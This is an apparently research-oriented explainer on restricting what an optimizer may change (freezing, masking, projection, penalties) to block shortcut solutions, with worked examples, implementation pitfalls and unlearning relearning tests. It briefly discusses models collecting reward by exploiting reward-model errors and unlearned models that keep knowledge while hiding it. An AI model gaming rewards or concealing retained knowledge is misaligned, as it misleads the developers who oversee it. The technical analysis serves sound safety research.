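# Closing shortcut solutions by restricting what an optimizer is allowed to change

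## What a shortcut solution is, and four ways to restrict an optimizer

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting a large set of numbers until the model scores well on a measure its designers chose, called the training objective. The objective stands in for something the designers care about, but a model can often score well without providing it. A way of doing so is called a shortcut solution. Designers can try to prevent shortcuts with a better objective or better training examples, but these can be expensive, and sometimes nobody knows how to produce them. Another approach is to keep the objective and limit which of the model's numbers training may change, or in which combinations. Any such limit is called a restriction.

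Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have tried such restrictions on several problems. Training a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge may only hide it. Training for reward can produce a model that collects the reward without doing the task. Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on everything else, and correcting a single fact can disturb many others. Further training on harmless data can weaken a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests, which some researchers try to preserve by freezing layers or neurons and others by projecting the updates. Where developers cannot keep unwanted learning out, they can try to confine it to parameters that they later delete. In each case, someone must first find the parameters that carry the shortcut, and then test for displacement, in which another route to the same unwanted result replaces the blocked shortcut.

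### How training arrives at a solution

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. These are its parameters, or weights. A formula that estimates the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number, its age by another and adding the results has two parameters. The leading language models have upwards of a trillion, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from an AI company. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples, so lower is better. For each parameter one can calculate how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient, g. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

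θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ is the list of all parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The optimizer is the procedure that computes and applies these steps, often many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is additional, usually much shorter, training of a model that has already been trained at length.

This procedure doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes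 moved. Networks also learn shortcuts outside toy problems. One that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

A footnote in that paper bears directly on restrictions. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut. The designer would have closed it by limiting the model, with the pictures and the loss unchanged. (The white pixels would still have been there to count.)

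One explanation for why networks learn position instead of shape treats learning as compression, which favours the rule with the lowest total number of bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calculates this total as the bits needed to state the rule, plus the extra bits per example caused by its poor fit, multiplied by the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and adds 0.1 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and adds none. The shortcut has the lower total below 10,000 examples, and the intended rule has the lower total above that. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, networks changed from one feature to another along the path that this kind of calculation predicts. On this account, more data of the same kind will never dislodge a shortcut that fits the training data perfectly, because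 the shortcut adds no extra bits per example.

Another answer is that networks learn some features faster than others. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) illustrates this with coloured digits, where a network learns the colour early and the shape only later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, gradient descent learns features shared by most of the training examples faster, and that these features still have more influence on the output after training. Besides frequency, ease of extraction matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how easily a network can extract a feature from how reliably the feature predicts the answer, and finds that enough ease can outweigh lower reliability. A shortcut can therefore be simpler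 or easier because it is short to state, quick to learn or, as in the example further down, achievable with small weights. These properties usually occur together, but they are different.

### Freezing and masking

Freezing holds a chosen set of parameters S at their current values throughout training. In a plain gradient step it is enough to set their gradient to zero:

gᵢ = 0 for every i in S

Some optimizers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, or carry momentum over from earlier gradients. An implementation has to exempt the frozen parameters from both.

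Freezing most of a model is routine. The weights of a language model sit in large matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) freezes such a matrix W and adds a small trainable correction beside it:

W′ = W + γBA

B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so together they have far fewer entries than W. Their shared dimension is the adapter's rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), so the adapter changes nothing at first.

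This restriction is severe for some purposes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) surveys earlier results in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on the language model Llama-2-7B. But Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when the training signal was a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. It estimates that one such run conveys about 320,000 bits of information, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters in which to store them. Reducing the number of trainable parameters is therefore unlikely to prevent a shortcut by itself, and which parameters remain trainable matters much more.

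Gradient masking multiplies the gradient, entry by entry, by a list m of zeros and ones:

g ← m ⊙ g

If m never changes, this is the same as freezing. But m can also depend on the training example, so that a parameter learns from some examples and not from others. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) effectively used such a mask to measure the localization of shortcuts. They let images with a planted shortcut change only chosen blocks of a network, while clean images trained the rest.

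### Projection

Freezing and masking restrict parameters one at a time, but a change in behaviour usually involves many parameters moving together in certain proportions. Those proportions define a direction in parameter space, and projection restricts directions. If the columns of a matrix U are directions of length one at right angles to each other, then Uᵀg lists how much of the gradient g lies along each, and UUᵀg combines those components into a step in the full parameter space. This projection has two opposite uses.

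A block-list projection removes the listed directions and keeps everything else:

g ← (I − UUᵀ)g

An allow-list projection keeps only the part of the gradient g that lies along the listed directions, which are the columns of U. The optimizer computes its update from the shorter vector Uᵀg, then multiplies that update by U to get a step for the whole model.

Block lists and allow lists have mirror-image formulas but different risks. A block list leaves open every route its author didn't think of, while an allow list closes all of those routes but may also rule out the intended solution.

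Block lists came into deep learning as a defence against forgetting. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues' *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) blocks the directions that would most change a network's outputs on examples from earlier tasks. After training on five tasks in sequence, each a differently scrambled version of the same digit-recognition problem, the network was 79.5% accurate on the first task, compared with 60.6% under ordinary training. The paper also proves that the projected step still points downhill on the new loss, unless the projection removes the whole gradient. This helps a network learn a new task without losing an old one, but it also means that an optimizer blocked from taking a shortcut can keep lowering the loss by whatever routes remain. The protection is also local, because the blocked directions are correct for the weights at which they were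 computed, and large learning rates weakened the method.

GaLore, a family of optimizers that *No Subspace to Track* (2026) analyses, is a working example of an allow list. It keeps only the few directions along which the current gradient is largest, and recomputes them at intervals. GaLore does this to save memory, and the directions it allows are exactly the ones training would have favoured anyway, so an allow list meant to exclude shortcuts needs directions chosen some other way.

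The timing of the projection within a step also matters, because the optimizer can reintroduce movement along a blocked direction after the gradient has been projected. Most language-model training uses an optimizer called Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so that parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. For example, if the blocked direction for two parameters is (2, 1), the gradient (−0.2, 0.4) has no component along it, because 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.4 = 0. Adam turns this gradient into a step proportional to (−1, 1), which does have a component along the blocked direction, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

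*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning a language model of half a billion parameters on eight examples while blocking almost all directions in its weight matrices. For a matrix, the restricted update is (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ), where V contains the blocked input directions and U the blocked output directions. Projecting the gradient before Adam left 69% of the final weight change in blocked directions, while projecting the step that Adam produced left none. The order makes no difference under plain gradient descent. When a projection is reported to have failed, it is worth checking whether it was applied to the gradient or to the optimizer's step.

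### Penalties

A penalty forbids nothing. It adds a term to the loss that makes some changes costly:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ cᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the value of parameter i before training, cᵢ sets how strongly changes to that parameter are penalized, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. As cᵢ grows without limit, the penalty becomes equivalent to freezing parameter i.

A common choice of penalty strength for each parameter is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when that parameter changes slightly. It is the square of the rate at which the log-probability of an output changes with the parameter, averaged over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. A penalty weighted this way is called elastic weight consolidation, and some methods for editing facts also use it. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*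 (van de Ven, 2025) reports that it raised average accuracy over a sequence of five image tasks from 69.5% to 84.9%, and to between 83% and 84% with the cruder estimates of the Fisher information that most software uses. The penalty strengths depend on which inputs are included in the average, so a parameter that matters only for other inputs gets little or no penalty.

The penalty can also fall on what the model does instead of on its weights. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

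KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

It is zero when the two agree. If a reference model answers yes or no with equal probability and the trained model says yes 90% of the time, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is about 0.37. A KL penalty charges the model for this distance. (For small changes the two kinds of penalty are close relatives, since the Fisher information describes how KL divergence grows as the weights begin to move.)

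When language models are trained on human preferences, the trainer usually maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model's earlier self, called the reference model. The penalty is there because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as tilting the reference model toward high-reward answers. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. An answer that was a million times rarer than another therefore becomes equally likely once its reward is about 14β higher, even if it got that reward by exploiting an error. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that several groups have reported better performance without the KL term, so a developer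 who cares only about the score has some reason to drop it.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Restrictions can apply to a model's weights, activations or outputs, and people sometimes confuse these. Freezing, masking, projection and the Fisher penalty limit changes to the weights, while a KL penalty limits changes to the outputs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. One can penalize changes in them or keep them fixed along chosen directions.

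Even when a layer's weights are frozen, its activations change if an earlier layer feeds it different numbers. A restriction on outputs or activations is closer to the behaviour the designer cares about, but it applies only to the inputs on which it is computed. Chavan and colleagues tried restricting both weights and outputs in their work on forgetting. A KL penalty toward the original model failed to prevent forgetting when weak and suppressed the new learning when strong. Restricting the weights kept the model's output probabilities on general text two to four times closer to the original than unrestricted fine-tuning did. This is one method tested by its inventors, and forgetting is an easier problem than a shortcut that the optimizer is rewarded for taking, but the result shows that a limit on weights can preserve outputs better than a limit on outputs.

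### A model with three features

A small example makes the differences visible. Let y be the right answer. A model receives three features: a large shortcut equal to 3y, a small shortcut equal to 2y, and the intended feature, equal to y. It multiplies each by a weight and adds:

output = w₁(3y) + w₂(2y) + w₃(y)

The output is right whenever 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 1, and infinitely many combinations of weights satisfy this. The designer wants (0, 0, 1), which ignores the shortcuts, because they may disappear once the model is in use.

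The weights start at zero, with y = 1 and half the squared error as the loss. The first gradient is −(3, 2, 1). A step with η = 0.05 gives weights of (0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and an output of 0.70, and the next step gives weights of (0.195, 0.13, 0.065) and an output of 0.91. Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 2, 1), so the weights stay on the line through zero in that direction, and the only solution on that line is (3, 2, 1)/14. At that solution, the large shortcut supplies 3 × 3/14 of the output, or 64%, the small shortcut supplies 2 × 2/14, or 29%, and the intended feature supplies 1/14, or 7%.

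This is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves that when a linear problem has more unknowns than equations, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps reaches the minimum-norm solution. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that the starting point alone produces this preference, without an added penalty.

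Now restrict the optimizer.

Freezing w₁ at zero removes the large shortcut. The gradient becomes a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and the solution is (0, 2, 1)/5. The small shortcut now supplies 2 × 2/5 = 80% and the intended feature 20%. In this simplest form of displacement, most of the large shortcut's share moves to the small one.

We can instead penalize the weights, with a penalty coefficient on w₁ nine times as large as on the others. Each optimal weight is then proportional to its feature's size divided by its penalty coefficient, so the weights are proportional to (3/9, 2, 1). The contributions are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1, or 17%, 67% and 17%. These shares are the same for every λ, and a larger λ only makes the total fall further short of y.

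The part of (3, 2, 1) that lies along the direction (3, 2, 0) is (3, 2, 0) itself, so blocking that single direction leaves (0, 0, 1). Only w₃ moves, and the intended feature supplies 100%.

| Restriction | Weights | Large shortcut | Small shortcut | Intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/14, 2/14, 1/14 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Freeze w₁ at zero | 0, 2/5, 1/5 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Charge w₁ nine times as much | 1/18, 1/3, 1/6 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
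| Block (3, 2, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Block (2, 1, 0) | −1/6, 1/3, 5/6 | −50% | 67% | 83% |

Projection's perfect score is little reason to prefer it, since freezing w₁ and w₂ together would have done as well. Both methods require the designer to know about both shortcuts, and projection also requires knowing their proportions. The last row of the table shows the result when the designer guesses the proportions as (2, 1, 0). The intended feature has a large share, but the two shortcuts partly cancel, and if only the small one disappears, the model gives a third of the right answer.

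The example is more favorable than real training in several ways. The quantity that training minimizes in it is specific to one architecture and one optimizer. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves that in deeper linear networks gradient descent minimizes other quantities, between the sum of squared weights and the sum of their absolute values. If training minimized the sum of absolute values here, the large shortcut would supply the whole prediction. Adam would change the three weights by equal steps, and the features would supply 50%, 33% and 17% of the prediction. The example's bias also depends on all three features predicting y perfectly. In the noisy data of Hermann and colleagues, linear models showed little bias toward the easier feature, but a single nonlinear hidden layer produced one, and more depth increased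 it.

Real networks also have far more than three routes. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shortcuts in image networks are spread over all the layers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed that suppressing one shortcut in an image classifier can strengthen others. In the eight-example test by Chavan and colleagues, the projection blocked 99% of the directions on each side of a matrix, which for a square matrix leaves about one ten-thousandth of the possible changes. The training loss still fell to about 0.00001. The task was designed to be easy, but many shortcuts are also easy to learn.

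Most importantly, the designer in the example knew which weight carried which feature. Nobody has that mapping for a language model, so a restriction can only be as good as the designer's guess about where the shortcut lies.

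## Finding the shortcut and choosing which parameters to restrict

Without a map of where a model's shortcuts lie, designers have to build a partial one by experiment. The work goes in this order:

1. Show that the model uses a shortcut, by removing the information it should rely on or by testing it where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
2. Locate what carries the shortcut.
3. Choose the unit to restrict: whole layers, single neurons or weights, or directions.
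4. Choose between a hard limit (freezing, masking or projection) and a soft one (a penalty).
5. Check during training that the limit holds.

### Where shortcuts form in image networks

Researchers can most easily show that a network uses a shortcut when they planted the shortcut themselves. In one experiment, Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each training photo, and in nearly all photos the digit indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, then misclassified 25.3% of test photos in which the digit was unrelated to the class. The same network trained on photos with unrelated digits misclassified 4.3%.

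To find which layers produced the extra 21 points of error, they divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies side by side. At each step, one copy learned from clean photos and the other from the same photos with the shortcut added. After each step, they copied chosen blocks from the first network into the second, so only the second network's other blocks learned from the shortcut. Training the copies in parallel let each block adapt to its neighbours as they changed, as it would in ordinary training. A reversed version of the experiment started from the network with the shortcut and trained chosen blocks on clean photos.

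This gives two measures for any group of blocks. Encoding is the amount by which the error falls when that group learns from clean photos and the rest learn the shortcut. Forgetting is the amount by which the error rises when that group learns the shortcut and the rest learn from clean photos. (The name refers to useful features that the group has lost.)

In the digit experiment, keeping the single most important block clean removed 49–76% of the extra error, depending on the architecture. But exposing only one block to the shortcut caused at most 10% of that error, whichever block it was. No block produces the shortcut alone, although keeping any one of several blocks clean can interrupt it.

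Where a network encodes the shortcut varies with the dataset and the architecture. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the digit. When the shortcut was instead a correlation between gender and hair colour in photos of faces, the fifth block accounted for 59%. In an older convolutional network, the fourth block accounted for 72% of the encoding of the digit. Across all experiments with fine-tuned networks, the dataset explained 46% of the variation in where encoding happens and the architecture explained 26%. Forgetting depended more on the optimizer and on how reliably the shortcut predicted the class.

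Training only the final layer on clean photos gave more uniform results. With the most reliable shortcuts, it removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, even though every earlier block had learned the shortcut. Most of the useful features were still in the network, but the final layer had stopped using them.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether a designer can use these measurements to choose what to freeze. They froze all blocks but one for most of fine-tuning and regressed the improvement on the localization scores and a few indicators of layer position. The regression explained 32% of the variation, compared with 54% when they lowered a block's learning rate instead and almost none when they changed its weight decay. So localization helps, but a designer who relied on it alone would often freeze the wrong block. The method also needs a clean version of the training data, which a designer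 could simply train on instead.

### Layers, neurons or directions

Similarly, locating a fact or behavior in a language model does not always show which layers to edit or freeze to control it. The best layer for editing a fact is often not the one where tests locate it, and freezing the layers that tests associate with refusals has failed to preserve refusals.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared which layers to train to stop a chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training only layer 13, where the model's activations visibly separate these requests from harmful ones, raised compliance with the harmless requests to only 53% on the hardest benchmark. Training layers 14 to 24 gave 62%, and training layers 12 to 22, which the researchers had chosen by comparing ordinary requests with harmful ones, gave 77%.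 These last two blocks each contain eleven layers, so moving the block by two layers made a difference of 15 points.

Directions can also be misleading, because some of what looks like a direction for recognising harm comes from the similar wording of refusals. The same study took its blocked directions from the gradients of harmful prompts paired with refusals, where ten directions contained 78% of the gradients' squared length. When the researchers paired harmless prompts with the same refusals, ten directions still contained 57%.

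A designer can also wait until training is under way to choose which parameters to restrict. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, track how the distribution of Fisher information changes in each group of parameters, and freeze a group once its distribution settles. In one image model, the average change differed elevenfold between layers, and it also differed between groups within a layer. This method is a sensible way to save computation, but it has a weakness as a defence against shortcuts, because a group may settle after it has learned the shortcut, and freezing would then preserve it.

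### Fixed weights and changed inputs

Suppose a frozen neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1). An input of 0.4 gives an output of 0. If training elsewhere in the network raises that input to 0.7, the output becomes 0.4, even though the neuron's weights haven't changed.

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) develops this point into a set of rules called Guarded Freezing. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Training any earlier layer can thus change the input to a frozen neuron, so what to freeze depends on whether one can cut the paths from trainable neurons to frozen ones.

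Where one can cut them, Aguilar freezes the neurons that contribute most. A neuron's capacity cᵢ is its typical activation (the root mean square) multiplied by the length of its vector of outgoing weights. Its removal-value is

Φᵢ = N cᵢ / (E − cᵢ)

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. Within a layer this ranks neurons exactly as capacity does. The formula matters when a single threshold covers several layers.

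Where the paths remain open, the score applies to individual weights and estimates how much damage a change would do. If a layer computes y = Wx, changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by δ changes yᵢ by δxⱼ. The damage depends on the size of the input and not on the current size of the weight. Aguilar's drift-value is

πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared input and rᵢ measures how strongly the rest of the block amplifies a change in yᵢ. Calculating it takes only a forward pass over some unlabelled text. The derivation assumes that training changes all weights by about the same amount, which is roughly true of Adam.

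The first rule did well in a small convolutional network that learned to classify photos and then to read house numbers. With 70% of the neurons frozen and the incoming paths cut, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on photos, compared with 52.1% for DEFT, an earlier selection rule. Accuracy on house numbers was about 81% for both. With the paths left open, the rule did worse than freezing random neurons.

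For transformers, Aguilar froze the attention weights, which move information between positions in the input, and then 35.2% of the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. The language model Qwen3-1.7B learned 150 invented facts, and the vision model DINOv3 learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes. The table gives each model's accuracy on tasks it could do before this training. For the language model, this is the lowest of its scores on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%.

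| Weights held fixed | Language model | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| All (before fine-tuning) | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| None | 26.3% | 2.5% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 9.7% |
| Attention and random feed-forward weights | 42.6% | 18.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward weights with the highest drift-value | 50.2% | 44.0% |

The language model learned about 99% of the new facts under all of these restrictions, so the better scores did not come from learning less. But even with the best mask, the model lost much of its old ability. Fisher information, which needs gradients, did as well as drift-value in the language models after 40 passes through the data. The experiments also used deliberately high learning rates.

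Masks also become outdated as training continues. When Aguilar recalculated the scores after 40 passes, the new Fisher mask shared about half its weights with the old one, while the new drift-value mask shared about three quarters with the old one. After 160 passes, the original drift-value mask was 4 points ahead of the original Fisher mask in one model, with no clear difference in three other settings. Recalculating the Fisher mask every 20 passes closed the gap.

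Aguilar studied forgetting, but the mechanism also applies to shortcuts. A frozen neuron that detects a shortcut can still receive a stronger signal from the layers before it, and trainable layers after it can give its output more weight.

### A full case: questions about videos

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) carried out the whole procedure on language models that also take video as input, in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 57,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips. The options for each question describe the same objects and differ only in how the action unfolds over time, such as covering something or uncovering it.

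Before training, they removed every question that the model got right three times out of three without the video. On the remaining test questions, its accuracy without the video was 19.3%, below the 25.7% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with the video from 49.1% to 89.6%, but it also raised accuracy without the video to 49.8%. The model had learned regularities in the wording of questions and options. The filter had missed these because the model did not use them before fine-tuning. The same happened in the first pass through the data, with as few as 1,000 training questions, and in all seven models they tried.

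The shortcut is not a useful prior, even though seeing the video still adds 40 points to the model's accuracy on the original questions. On Perception Test, which has different videos and wording, fine-tuning raised accuracy without the video from 21.3% to 38.3% but left accuracy with the video unchanged at 61.1%.

Freezing whole weights would have been a poor remedy, because the same weights process text and video. The researchers therefore looked for directions. They gave the original model 400 questions without videos or answers, and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix that fine-tuning would adapt. If the columns of H are these n input vectors, the matrix

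C = HHᵀ/n

describes which directions they occupy. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions with the most squared length, and the researchers kept just enough of them to contain 95% of the total. For this model that meant about 250 directions out of 3,584 per matrix. Questions outside the 400 fell almost as fully within the same directions, so the sample was large enough.

Fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter BA beside each of these matrices. With the text directions as the columns of U, the researchers applied a block-list projection after every optimizer step:

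A ← A(I − UUᵀ)

For any input u within the blocked directions, Au is now zero, so the adapted matrix gives the same output for u as the original. Because every adapted matrix is restricted this way, text without video produces nearly the same activations as before at every layer, which keeps Aguilar's problem of changed inputs small. The adapter can still learn because the video changes the activations at the text positions. With a video present, the share of these activations' squared length inside the blocked directions falls from 95% to 88%, leaving 12% that the adapter can use.

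The criterion for success was the gain in text-only accuracy that fine-tuning had added. The projection leaves alone whatever the original model could already infer from text, such as which actions usually go with which objects, so it would make no sense to demand that text-only accuracy fall to zero. The researchers compared several remedies by this criterion:

| Method | Accuracy with video | Text-only gain (points) |
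|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 30.5 |
| Reshuffle the answer options | 89.4% | 30.2 |
| Discount answers that a text-only model predicts | 83.4% | 13.3 |
| Penalize answers that stay likely without the video | 87.0% | 26.1 |
| Block random directions, equally many | 89.6% | 30.4 |
| Block text directions, once before training | 88.7% | 30.0 |
| Block text directions, once after training | 82.4% | 2.4 |
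| Block text directions, after every step | 89.2% | 6.0 |

Projection after every step removed 80% of the added gain and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The remaining 6 points only bring the model up to chance, since the filter had pushed it below. The random directions are a matched control, and they show that the restriction's location mattered rather than its size. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%, and the restricted model also outperformed the ordinarily fine-tuned one on five other unfamiliar benchmarks.

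The projection looked less effective when the researchers left the video in place but stopped the text positions from reading it. Accuracy was then 19.5% for the original model, 49.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.2% after fine-tuning with the projection. By that measure the projection removed 64% of the shortcut, so some of it had probably formed outside the blocked directions. The restriction also blocks every new use of text along those directions, including valid ones.

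The researchers could make the model use only the shortcut by leaving out the video, and could then record where in the model this happened. Most shortcuts are harder to separate from the intended solution.

### Hard and soft limits

The two remedies in the table that changed the loss left more of the shortcut in place and reduced accuracy more than the hard limit did. Tightening the hard limit did not measurably reduce accuracy. When Shin and colleagues blocked enough directions to contain 99% of the squared length, about a quarter of the input space, the text-only gain fell to 1.1 points and accuracy with the video was 89.5%. A hard limit is a good choice when the blocked directions contain little that the task needs. When the shortcut and the intended solution share directions, a penalty still lets the optimizer use those directions, though it may then take the shortcut despite the penalty.

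Penalties also interact badly with Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient enters the running average by which Adam divides each step. *AdamO* (2026) illustrates this with a constant task gradient of 1 and a penalty gradient that is large at the first step and zero afterwards. If that first penalty gradient is 100, then with Adam's usual settings the steps toward the task are still only about a tenth of their normal length a hundred steps later. *AdamO* instead applies the penalty as a separate correction after Adam has computed its step, and caps the correction at a fixed fraction of that step.

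### Restrictions that leak

A restriction can be right on paper and fail in the code. The commonest trap is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In AdamW, a common version of Adam, a weight with zero gradient still follows

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

where λ is here the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a weight loses one part in 100,000 per step, or about 8% over 8,000 steps.

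Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report the effect of this on a real training run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They added 32,000 word pieces from Indian languages to the vocabulary of a model with 30 billion parameters. They then tried to train only the new rows of its vocabulary matrices by setting all other gradients to zero. Over 8,000 steps, the rows that were meant to stay fixed drifted by about 4%. On HellaSwag, an English multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, the model scored 79.0% before the new rows were added and 71.5% just after. The training run then lowered its score to 34.0%.

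They fixed the leak by saving the frozen rows before each step, restoring them afterwards, and checking that every bit was identical. The English score was still just 50.0% when they trained the new rows only on Indian languages, because the new word pieces competed with the old ones for probability in the model's output. Making a tenth of the training text English brought the score back to 79.0%.

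An older implementation of weight decay adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. As *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out, each weight with no other gradient then moves toward zero by about the learning rate η per step, whatever its size. At η = 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 would reach zero in about a hundred steps.

Momentum can keep moving a restricted weight when a mask is switched on and off, or when a developer freezes something partway through training. Adam moves each weight by an average of recent gradients, and with the usual settings 90% of that average survives each step. *ANCORA* (2026) calculates that a weight keeps moving in its old direction for about ten steps after its gradient becomes zero. If a developer zeroes a parameter's gradient because training has started to go wrong, the parameter therefore keeps moving the same way for several more steps. Skipping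 the update altogether prevents this. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes a version of AdamW that leaves a parameter untouched on any step on which it has no gradient. If the mask has applied since the start of training, the problem does not arise because there is no momentum to carry over.

The remaining trap is the one that Chavan and colleagues measured, in which Adam moves a projected gradient back into blocked directions. It affects allow lists as much as block lists. Suppose a model has two parameters and only the direction (1, 2) is allowed. The gradient (0.1, 0.2) lies exactly along it. At its first step Adam divides each entry by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1), leaving aside the minus sign. The blocked direction is (2, −1), which has length √5, and the component of the step along it is

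(1 × 2 − 1 × 1)/√5 ≈ 0.45

The whole step has length √2 ≈ 1.41, so about 32% of its length lies along the direction that was supposed to be closed.

How much leaks depends on the restriction. Chavan and colleagues blocked almost all directions, and most of the final weight change leaked into them. The over-refusal study blocked only ten directions, with weight decay switched off. At the end of training, 3.6% to 4.7% of the length of the rescaled gradients lay in those ten directions, which was 84% to 89% less than without the projection. That much leakage may be tolerable when the goal is to reduce needless refusals, but less so when every bit of movement along a blocked direction increases the optimizer's reward.

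In the example, projecting the step (1, 1) instead of the gradient gives (0.6, 1.2), which is again a multiple of (1, 2). Projecting the weights also works. Shin and colleagues did this after every step and did not change Adam's running averages, since the next projection removes any movement those averages cause in the blocked directions. In a model without an adapter, the projection has to apply to the change since the start of training, θ − θ⁰, because projecting θ itself would also delete what the original model had stored along those directions.

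The leak is easy to measure whichever method a developer uses. Shin and colleagues divided the length of the adapter's component in the blocked directions by the adapter's total length. When they projected after every step, the ratio stayed at zero, to numerical precision. When they projected only once, before training, it reached 0.20 after one pass through the data and 0.30 by the fourth. Ordinary fine-tuning ended at 0.34, compared with the 0.26 expected of random directions.

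## Removing knowledge from a trained model instead of hiding it

Language models learn things in training that their developers may later want to remove, such as a person's phone number or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Training a new model without that text usually costs too much, so developers try to change the existing one, which is called unlearning. They use a forget set of examples of the knowledge to remove and a retain set of examples of the knowledge to keep. Afterwards the model should fail on the forget set, do as well as before on the retain set, and hold no trace of the removed knowledge that later training could restore. Unlearning objectives usually score only the model's behaviour on the two sets, so a model can satisfy them by keeping the knowledge and learning not to express it.

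### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

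where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a relearning test. They split a set of unrelated facts into two parts, T and V, and unlearned both. Then they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Knowing the facts in T gives almost no help in guessing those in V, so accuracy that returns on V must come from information still in the weights. (As a check, they retrained a model on the invented birthdays of some people and tested it on others it had never seen. It got at most 31.2% right, where guessing gives about 25%.)

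They unlearned facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in its original training, using 628 questions for T and 157 for V. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. Even when they made one method so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, most of the facts were still recoverable.

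Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely reversed unlearning in two models by training them on unrelated data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities.

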